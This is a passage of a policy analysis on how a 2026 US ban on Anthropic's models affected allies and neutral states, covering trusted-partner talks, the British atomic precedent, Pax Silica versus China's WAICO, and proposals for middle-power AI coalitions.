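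In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said researchers, companies and hospitals had all lost a model they were studying or testing. The former security minister Tom Tugendhat said the country could not go on like this "and remain sovereign". Neither was in the government, which was quietly asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

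The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, did not blame Washington. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). But he thought Canada would be making a mistake if it didn't build more of its own AI and find other suppliers. The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, asked only that any solution not discriminate against partners.

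President Emmanuel Macron of France called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" and warned that France wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight. The same week, he said he had made a forceful plea to Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States, Newsday reported. The warning is consistent with the plea if he meant it to win back access, rather than to signal that France had already decided to do without American models.

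### The trusted-partner talks

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, delegates and Lutnick discussed a scheme that would exempt a few "trusted partners" from the ban, allowing them to use restricted American models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies.

If a whole allied country qualifies for access, its government can decide which hospitals or power companies should have the model. If only companies qualify, Washington can choose them one by one, and the allied government may have no more say than a customer does.

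On 17 June Macron led further talks with other leaders and the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The main argument for wider access, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, was that allies could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. G7 leaders pledged to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, Euronext reported, but the ban was still in place when they left Evian.

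The first trusted partners were American. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. This meant that a French engineer at an approved company in California could use Mythos, even though the French government could not. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

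On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the US government on rules for releasing these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

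### What changed after July

On the day access to Fable returned to what it had been, only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic was still discussing with Washington when foreign Glasswing partners could regain access. The European Commission was still asking for Mythos and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

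Anthropic's new commitments also put the US government ahead of other governments. The company promised US agencies early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and threat reports before publication. The same announcement included no such promises to allied governments.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

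Other evidence from the autumn is more reassuring for allies, who do get access to the best models, though often late and without a right to it. OpenAI let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, though it didn't have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In December the British institute published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, so its exclusion from Anthropic's pre-release tests seems to have been brief.

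Money that governments committed because of the ban is harder to find. Four days after the order, a British minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, made up of £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers can't design programmes of that size in four days, so the order gave them a new argument for spending they had already planned.

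Some contracts did move, though the ban probably sped up a change that was already under way. Tom's Hardware reported that France cited the loss of Anthropic's models when it announced that it would replace Palantir, an American data analysis company, with a French supplier. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said American companies were also signing backup contracts with foreign providers of open-weight models. But European governments had been turning away from Palantir before June. In April, German media reported that Germany's armed forces would not give the company contracts because they were worried about private access to national data.

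In late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European countries moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to work with the American industry where they could and build around it where they couldn't. This is a form of hedging, in which a state keeps its ties while reducing its dependence. It looks very different from the break with American technology that some speeches in June seemed to promise.

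### Canada's sovereign AI programme

Canada's response is among the most developed. On 29 October Carney spoke at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, to make an announcement on Canada's digital sovereignty in AI. The announcement builds on a national strategy from June called "AI for All", which aims to protect Canadians from harm, encourage them to use AI, build infrastructure under Canadian control and help domestic companies grow.

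The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how Canada is building its own capacity, passing laws against specific harms instead of one law for all AI, and forming coalitions with different countries on different issues. David Lametti, the Canadian ambassador to the United Nations, said the country did not want to rely on big technology companies "south of the border".

Canada has cheap energy and a long record in AI research, but American companies have bought many of the resulting businesses and hired many of the researchers. Canada's main weakness is computing power. The government has committed C$2 billion to computing power under a programme that dates from 2024, while Meta is spending C$13 billion on a single data centre in Alberta. Because an American company will own that data centre, its location alone would not protect Canadian users from an American order.

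Canadian computing capacity will be harder for foreigners to cut off but probably more expensive, and money spent on it can't be used to help Canadian businesses adopt AI. Critics complain that much of the strategy is voluntary and that nobody is in charge of coordinating national security across it. The Anthropic order was only one reason for the strategy. Canada was already in a trade war with the United States, and Carney had been calling on middle powers to strengthen themselves since his speech in Davos in January.

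### How Britain lost the atomic bomb and got it back

Britain has faced an American cut-off before. British scientists did much of the early work on the atomic bomb and then joined the Manhattan Project. At Quebec in 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to work together and not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1944 they agreed to keep cooperating after the war.

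In August 1946 Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The act banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements when they passed it.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. The government feared that the United States might not protect Britain, since NATO did not yet exist, but it also cared about status. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, reportedly said that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on top so that no future foreign secretary would have to put up with an American talking down to him.

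British ministers also tried bargaining. They had a claim to much of the uranium from the Belgian Congo, which the American programme badly needed. In January 1948 they gave up most of their share for two years, along with their say over when the United States could use the bomb. In return they received information on a few technical subjects, but nothing on how to make weapons. Britain traded a strong bargaining position for very little, which should worry any country that hopes to exchange chipmaking equipment for AI.

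Britain tested an atomic bomb off the Australian coast in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the US government became more interested in pooling its knowledge with allies. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to allow sharing with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and only Britain qualified. The two governments signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation the day after the amendment.

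Britain regained access to American nuclear technology largely because it had shown that it could manage without it. But it became dependent again in 1962, when it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles for its submarines, and it still uses American missiles. France received much less help, tested its own bomb in 1960 and kept a more independent force at a higher cost.

An ally that tried to build its own advanced AI, as Britain built its own bomb, would have a harder time than Britain did. Several of the scientists who built the British bomb had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed theirs. The British bomb was still a formidable weapon in 1952 even though it matched a 1945 design, whereas an AI model that matched the best one of 2026 might be almost worthless in 2032. The ally would have to catch up before the leader had moved too far ahead, and then keep pace with the best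 models.

Allies also have an alternative that Britain did not have with the atomic bomb, whose design nobody published. Chinese companies publish AI models that are only a few months behind the best American ones. An ally can use these immediately, though it may then depend on a Chinese company to keep publishing.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the right response depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. These two variables produce four scenarios.

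| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for allies. In it, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy, because the leaders have far more chips and have learned to prevent distillation. As the models' military and cyber abilities grow, American security agencies restrict them more tightly than in June 2026. Allied governments might win access for some of their agencies, but the public would not get the best systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some countries to find a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

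In Tiered Access, the gap is just as important but opens more slowly. An ally has time to negotiate for a place in the upper tier, and a trusted-partner scheme like the one discussed at Evian would be valuable. The ally could also strengthen its bargaining position by building a factory or data centre, which might be ready before the gap became overwhelming.

If American AI is only slightly better than the alternatives, an ally has much less to fear from being cut off, because it can switch. In Transform or Die, the main danger is that a country has powerful AI but changes its economy and public services too slowly to use it. Spending on retraining workers and modernising government would then do more good than spending on a national model. In Adopt for Advantage, AI resembles an ordinary technology, and the countries that put it to work first gain an edge.

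Governments have to choose before they know which scenario they are in, and that scenario may change. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore recommend choices that work in most scenarios, above all finding leverage in the supply chain. They point to Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s without knowing how important chips would become.

Late 2026 looks most like Transform or Die, because progress is fast and open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. But open-weight models lag further in cybersecurity, the field where Washington restricted access. Military and security agencies could therefore face a Chokepoint World while most businesses still had plenty of models to choose from.

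### How far the June ban can predict a response to AGI

The ban caused allies little material harm. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for a hospital or bank to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's models kept working. The finance professor Jay Ritter told DW at the time that investors expected Washington to lift the ban soon. Losing one new model for less than three weeks gave allies little reason to rebuild their economies around domestic AI.

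Losing AGI after years of using it would be far worse, and an ally might then accept sacrifices that looked absurd in June. But by the time it became clear that the United States would keep AGI to itself, the American lead could be too large for an allied project to catch up or for a shortage of chipmaking machines to matter.

Allies had help from inside the United States in June, but they may not have it next time. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so American companies lost access to the models too. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the controls, and the heads of Nvidia, Adobe and other companies lobbied the administration. If AI companies learn to check nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners without affecting American customers, who would then have much less reason to complain.

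Allies might also have no access to begin with. A company could build AGI and use it only for its own research, or share it only with the US government. Allies would then have to ask for new access, as the EU did with Mythos, rather than demand that lost access be restored.

The episode is better evidence of how Washington behaves than of how its allies would react. It shows that a US administration is willing to treat close allies like any other foreigners when it thinks a model is dangerous, and can do so within hours. The argument for doing so again would be stronger with a more powerful model.

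## How neutral states would choose

India, Indonesia, the Gulf states and most African countries have no defence treaty with the United States or China. Brazil is a partial exception because it belongs to the Rio Treaty, a 1947 inter-American defence pact, but it doesn't treat China as an enemy. The June 2026 order cut all these countries off from two American models, as it did Britain and France. Unlike Britain and France, most of them can turn to Chinese AI without worrying that an ally will stop protecting them.

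### What a neutral state would weigh

Price matters a great deal to a country that can't afford to develop its own models. The best Chinese open-weight models are free, so such a country would pay only for the computers that run them.

Downloading a model also prevents its developer from switching it off, and a hospital that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records abroad. A country that uses a model over the internet has neither protection, whether the supplier is American or Chinese. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia could become "mere data mines, testing grounds, or surveillance customers" for somebody else's AI strategy.

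But a downloaded model needs chips, and the best chips are American. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. A neutral state that runs Chinese models on American hardware depends on both powers.

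If only one country had AGI, neutral states would care more about security than price. They would have to consider whether that country might use its system against them, and what it would want in return for access.

### Which leader looks more threatening

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states balance, by building up arms or alliances, against the power that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. He based this largely on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He also argued that most rich countries sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union was closer to many of them and looked more aggressive.

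Walt identified four sources of threat. They apply differently to a distant democracy with AGI and a nearby authoritarian state with AGI.

| Source of threat | Distant democracy | Nearby authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | Great, and growing with its lead | Equally great |
| Distance | An ocean makes invasion harder but does not stop a cyberattack. | It can combine AI with troops who are already close. |
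| Offensive weapons | It can strike from the air, at sea and online. | It can do the same and also seize land. |
| Apparent intentions | Its debates are public, but an election can change its policy. | Its debates are mostly secret, and it may claim its neighbour's territory. |

Other things being equal, the nearby authoritarian state is more threatening, so its neighbours should move towards the distant democracy. But regime type is not one of Walt's four sources of threat, so being a democracy helps the leading state only if other countries believe it makes that state less aggressive. Many Latin Americans remember American support for coups against elected governments.

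The prediction therefore varies by country. India has a disputed border with China, so it should lean towards the United States. Brazil is far from China and much closer to the United States, so it has little reason to fear a Chinese AGI more than an American one. Kazakhstan has a long border with China and no ally likely to fight China on its behalf. Walt thought weak states in this position were the most likely to side with the power that threatens them.

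AGI could make distance less important, because software can cross an ocean as easily as a border. Neutral states would then pay more attention to how the leading state had treated other countries. The theory predicts military alignment better than it predicts what countries buy. A government that fears China may still use a free Chinese model if it can run the model on its own computers.

### What Washington offers

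Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that the EU joined in June, began in December 2025 and covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and models. By October 2026 it had 25 signatories. A wider group of 35 had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. Signatories to the Pax Silica declaration gain access to shared investment opportunities, but the declaration is not binding. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics consider the initiative unfocused and centred on the United States, but he still thinks it is the best group available for the job.

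Public funding is small so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system to check cargo, starting in Panama.

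A separate export programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, helps American companies sell AI abroad in complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries. Groups of companies assemble the packages, and no member may come from a "country of concern", a term that appears to include China, according to the South China Morning Post. US diplomats promote the packages, and the government helps to finance them. A complete package suits a country with few engineers, but it is harder to switch away from, because the buyer would have to replace everything at once.

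The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the United States had concentrated on courting rich neutral states, such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and had mostly overlooked Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. It warned that those three might ignore American complaints about their ties with China unless the United States made them an offer of its own.

In late June, while foreigners still had no access to Fable 5, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, called the push for home-grown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive" (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

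### What Beijing offers

China's main offer is its models. By August 2026 Alibaba's AI had become the most downloaded in the world, according to Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026). A government can use it without signing anything.

China also wants to help set the rules for AI. On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a way to narrow the technological gap between nations and promoted Chinese open-weight models as an alternative for countries that can't afford closed ones.

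Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is a formal international organisation, but its members seem to have promised little. Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement covers civilian AI, common standards and safety. It mentions no duty to share data, give China computing power or buy Chinese products, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

The Chinese offer could also get worse. Reuters reported in August that Beijing had been considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. Countries could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date if AI kept improving quickly. China might also keep an AGI to itself for the same security reasons as the United States. Its open-weight policy in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat neutral states if it reached AGI first.

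### The letter that told countries to choose

*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026) reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. In the draft, officials called the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" that countries could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not mention China, but an American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

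The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out whether the department would send it in that form, or when. A week later the department had not publicly adopted the position. On 22 October RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groups, so Washington had apparently not carried out the threat by then.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June, and the country became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. The Chinese embassy said that politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances". Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, predicted in The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026) that American pressure would fail, and said his country did not want AI to become a political tool.

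Kazakhstan can bargain with its uranium. It mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. But in June it signed agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a planned $10 billion site with 100,000 processors, and Washington could stop the project by refusing export licences. That would hurt Kazakhstan far more than expulsion from a non-binding group.

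The letter also asked countries to give up their insurance against losing American AI, two months after the June order had shown why they might need it. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to a country and a Chinese alternative is worth 80. If the country expects to lose American access for a tenth of the year, keeping the Chinese alternative is worth 8 a year, and Washington would have to offer more than that for exclusivity to be worthwhile. If American access never failed, the country would lose nothing by agreeing. Reliable access would therefore make the American demand much easier to accept.

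For now, a country that left WAICO would lose less than the full 8, because it could still download Chinese models. Doubts about American policy may be a bigger obstacle to leaving. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer asked why a government would bet on Trump's policies when they might not last.

In November, ten countries, including India, Qatar and the UAE, signed another Pax Silica declaration in San Francisco. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did most other members, so its absence does not show that Washington had punished it.

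### India: towards Washington, without an alliance

India has more reason than most neutral states to fear a Chinese lead. In June 2020 Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a clash on the disputed Himalayan border, and India responded by banning TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. But in January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host models from China's DeepSeek on its own servers. India was trying to keep Chinese companies away from its citizens' data while still using their technology.

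India's relations with Washington were poor when Pax Silica began. In August 2025 Trump had raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India was buying Russian oil. India was not among the first Pax Silica members, announced in December. Helberg denied that trade was the reason and called India a "highly strategic potential partner", according to *US Shifts AI Strategy*.

American companies were already investing heavily in India. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. In December, Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion over four years. Together these pledges are 130 times the proposed Pax Silica fund, and about 26 times the $1.25 billion that the Indian government approved for its own AI programme in 2024.

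India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi (Open's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026)). On 15 November it signed the San Francisco declaration, in which the partners agreed to protect critical technology together (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)).

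This is roughly what Walt would predict, since India moved towards the more distant power despite the tariffs. But India has not become an ally. It still belongs to BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, and neither declaration obliges it to support the United States in a crisis. The data centres will give India jobs and computing power but not much control, because Google and Microsoft will own them.

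### The UAE: chips in exchange for distance from China

The UAE relies on the United States for much of its defence, and its nearest threat is Iran. It also trades heavily with China and has no territorial dispute with it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (June 2025) observed that the Gulf states were close to both powers and had little incentive to choose decisively between them.

For years, Washington has pressed the UAE to choose between the United States and China. Talks on a $23 billion arms sale that included F-35 fighters stalled in 2021, partly over the UAE's use of equipment from China's Huawei. The Emirati AI company G42 later agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company.

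The largest deal came in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the American and Emirati governments announced a data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. One gigawatt was for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI and other American companies. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The preliminary agreement reportedly allowed it to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Six months later the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000.

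The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026. At the initiative's June summit, G42 proposed a system to continuously track the location and users of the American chips in its data centres (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*). In November the UAE signed the San Francisco declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

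Chatham House describes the UAE as having aligned itself from a position of strength. It has money, energy and land, which American companies want. But it has let Washington decide how many chips it may buy, and its leading AI company has volunteered to be monitored. In a crisis, Washington could stop new deliveries and would know where the chips already delivered were.

American conditions on hardware have not stopped the UAE, a close US partner, from building on Chinese models. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025, was built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen.

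### What foreign publics think

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 how much they trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate the use of AI effectively. It surveyed more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

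Fifteen of the 25 countries are American allies in NATO or the Asia-Pacific, including Germany, Turkey and Japan. The other ten are the United States, Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. The median therefore reflects allied opinion more than neutral opinion. The question was also about regulation, and someone who trusts the EU to write good rules may still prefer American or Chinese products. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats the EU's rights-based approach as a third model alongside America's market-led and China's state-led approaches, so a neutral country could adopt European rules whoever supplied its AI.

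In the same round of surveys, Pew asked people which country posed the greatest threat to their own. People in Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa most often named the United States, while Indians most often named Pakistan, followed by China. These answers fit the idea that countries judge threats according to their own circumstances, though the question did not mention AI.

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks Southeast Asian officials, academics, business people and other professionals whether their regional bloc should align with the United States or China if it were forced to choose. In early 2025, 52 per cent of 2,023 respondents chose the United States. A year earlier, a similarly narrow majority had chosen China.

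The regional average hides large differences. In 2025, 86 per cent of respondents in the Philippines, an American ally in a maritime dispute with China, chose the United States. In Vietnam, which has a similar dispute but no alliance with Washington, 74 per cent did. In Thailand, an American ally with no such dispute, 56 per cent chose China, as did 72 per cent in neutral Indonesia. In these four countries, a serious dispute with China predicted the answer better than an alliance with the United States. But the question was about alignment in general, and the results predate both the June 2026 order and the development of AGI by either the United States or China.

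Many Southeast Asian governments would rather not choose a side. Hass (2025), a former American official, argued that countries in the region would do better to stay between the two technological systems, even if both sides pressure them. A country seen as belonging entirely to one side would have fewer options and might become a target for the other.

### Whether middle powers could keep a choice together

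Brookings proposed in September 2026 that middle powers pool some of their AI capacity. Under what it calls "modular sovereignty", they would share expensive resources such as large training runs and computing power, and each country would control its own applications. They would keep using American products, and Chinese open-weight models where they could use them securely.

The plan concentrates on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other physical systems, where American companies are less dominant. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is already developing models for robots and industry. South Korea makes advanced memory chips, and Europe has large industrial customers.

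Government purchasing would provide much of the support for neutral states' own AI suppliers. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, compared with up to €10 billion of public money for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". If several governments committed a fixed share of their purchases to each other's suppliers, those suppliers could borrow against guaranteed sales. Airbus succeeded partly because it had binding orders and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

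Brookings acknowledges that the plan has several serious problems. It would need several hundred billion dollars, but the most likely sources could provide only tens of billions. Noetra would run on about 27,500 American processors, so Washington could still restrict its hardware. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and would be hard to beat on price. The United States might also retaliate, and the wording of the August letter was broad enough to cover a coalition that had nothing to do with China.

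The coalition's timeline is another weakness. Noetra aims to have a model for robots around 2030, and the first European gigafactories should open around mid-2028. If AI keeps speeding up as it did at Anthropic in 2026, one country could be far ahead before the coalition has much to offer.

The plan would also do little for most neutral states. Its core members, Japan, South Korea and Europe, are mostly American allies, and India appears only as a possible later member. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, which might suit the UAE but would leave little for Kenya. Members would also have to buy from each other in some industries even when a Chinese product was cheaper. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) proposes smaller partnerships based on what each country does well. A country with minerals or cheap energy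 could join one of these without first paying for a share of a frontier model, though it would still need somebody else's chips.

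## If a friendly state or a coalition of democracies were first

Middle powers would have far more say over AI if one of them reached AGI before the United States. The breakthrough could come from a company in an allied country, from Google DeepMind in London, or from several governments pooling their money and chips.

### How likely each route is

An independent European or Canadian company would have to reach advanced AI first with very few chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In late 2025, Negele and colleagues estimated that Europe's best models were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. By their count, Europe produced three notable models in 2024, while the United States produced 40 and China 15.

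A better algorithm could make up for some of the missing chips, as it did for DeepSeek. But the resulting lead would probably be short. Rivals would probably reproduce the algorithm within months, and American companies could run a copy of a European system on far more hardware than its inventor had.

Google DeepMind has a much better chance, but Negele and colleagues leave it out of their European count because its parent, Alphabet, is American. If Alphabet received an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, British researchers in London could lose access to a system they had built. Britain could forbid the company from moving the model abroad, but only if a copy was already in Britain.

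A pooled project would have more chips, but still far fewer than the United States. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will own about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5 per cent and all other countries except the United States 11 per cent, leaving about 69 per cent for the United States. Everyone outside the two superpowers would together have about as much as China and less than a quarter of the American total. Some of that computing power would be in countries that are not American allies, such as Malaysia.

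### Why Europe is unprepared

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele et al., December 2025, reissued May 2026) concludes that Europe is not ready for AGI. It examines whether European governments understand what is happening at the frontier of AI, whether Europe has the resources to compete, and whether its plans are adequate.

Britain does best at understanding AI, with at least 300 officials working on AI policy and tracking the technology. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and has no mandate for defence or national security. Germany had no equivalent institute.

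Resources are a bigger problem. EU start-ups attracted about 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI in the first half of 2024. Industrial electricity cost 158 per cent more in the EU than in the United States in 2023, and a new data centre takes about 48 months to get approval. Europe trains many AI researchers but loses many of the best to American companies. Customers also pay heavily for the best models. OpenAI's revenue was running at $10 billion a year by June 2025, while Mistral expected $60 million for the whole year.

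The EU's plans are growing but remain small by American standards. Five proposed "gigafactories" would have about 500,000 advanced chips in total by 2027 or 2028, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, but only about €7 billion of that is new public money. Tax and budget decisions need unanimity, so a single government can hold them up, as Hungary did when it vetoed €18 billion in aid for Ukraine.

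Negele and colleagues recommend that the European Commission first order a report on preparing for AGI, to be finished within six months. They argue that Europe could waste hundreds of billions of euros if it builds the wrong things. But they note that a year after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. If the Commission had ordered the AGI report in May 2026, a data centre inspired by it would probably not have been approved before late 2030, and construction would have come after that.

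### How a smaller leader would differ

A rival would be less afraid of Canada or the Netherlands with AGI than of the United States with it. A smaller country has fewer chips to run its system on and fewer factories and soldiers to put its inventions to use. The rival would therefore see less chance of the leader becoming unbeatable, and less reason for a preventive war.

But a smaller country is less risky to attack, which could tempt a rival even if the country's AI seemed only a modest danger. A rival might see little risk in bombing data centres in a country without nuclear weapons, unless it expected the United States to defend its ally. Britain and France would be safer than Canada because they can retaliate with their own nuclear weapons.

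If a smaller country reached advanced AI first, its promises might be easier to believe. Patell and Guest worry that a state with overwhelming power would no longer care about penalties. A country that still had to buy its chips abroad would care about them for longer, because its suppliers could punish it.

A friendly state's system would be easier to steal than an American one, because most allied governments can do less than the US government to help a company protect its model. A company that rents American data centres also relies on others for much of its physical security. If China stole the system, the friendly state could immediately lose its lead, and China would have a system that the United States might not yet have.

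China might not see much difference between an American AGI and one built by a US ally. If China expected the United States to take over a British system within months, it would have nearly as much reason to sabotage the British project as an American one.

### What Washington could do to an ally that was ahead

The simplest approach would be for an American company to buy the firm, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014. An allied government could block a sale, but would find it harder to stop the founders from leaving. Between 2008 and 2021, 30 per cent of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) moved abroad, mostly to the United States.

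Washington could also demand access to an ally's AI in return for military protection, intelligence and chips. Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent for an ally that agrees. Britain shared its atomic research with the United States during the Second World War, but Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946.

If the ally refused, the United States could withhold chips and cloud services. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, including most advanced chips. Washington could stop TSMC, in Taiwan, from selling to a company in France. Joe Biden's administration wrote rules, since revoked, that limited how many chips 18 EU countries could buy and controlled the export of closed model weights. An ally that relied on American cloud services could lose them in a day. Chips it already owned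 would keep working, but it could not easily buy more.

Europe could retaliate by delaying ASML's machines or refusing to service them, but Negele and colleagues warn that doing so might break the American rule. It could also restrict access to its market of 440 million people. Both sides would lose a great deal, so a bargain seems more likely than a full embargo. The United States would provide chips and protection, and the ally would share its system. The ally's lead would then become a joint one, on terms that would depend on how long the ally could hold out.

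### Four designs for a coalition

Several proposals would settle such terms in advance. They differ mainly in how much control they leave to the United States.

| Design | Who decides | Who gets access | What a non-member would fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's entente | The member democracies, with no stated voting rule | Members first, then countries that support the coalition's aims | Losing access to chips and facing a stronger military bloc |
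| G7 coalition | The United States leads and allies help to set standards | Partners, under shared rules for frontier models | Having to follow rules it did not help to write |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The United States on most matters, with an allied veto on the biggest | Members, with limited access for countries that stop frontier training | Exclusion from all trade in AI |
| Middle-power projects | The participating governments, deal by deal | Participants, mainly to computing power | Losing contracts and being left without a partner |

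### Amodei's entente

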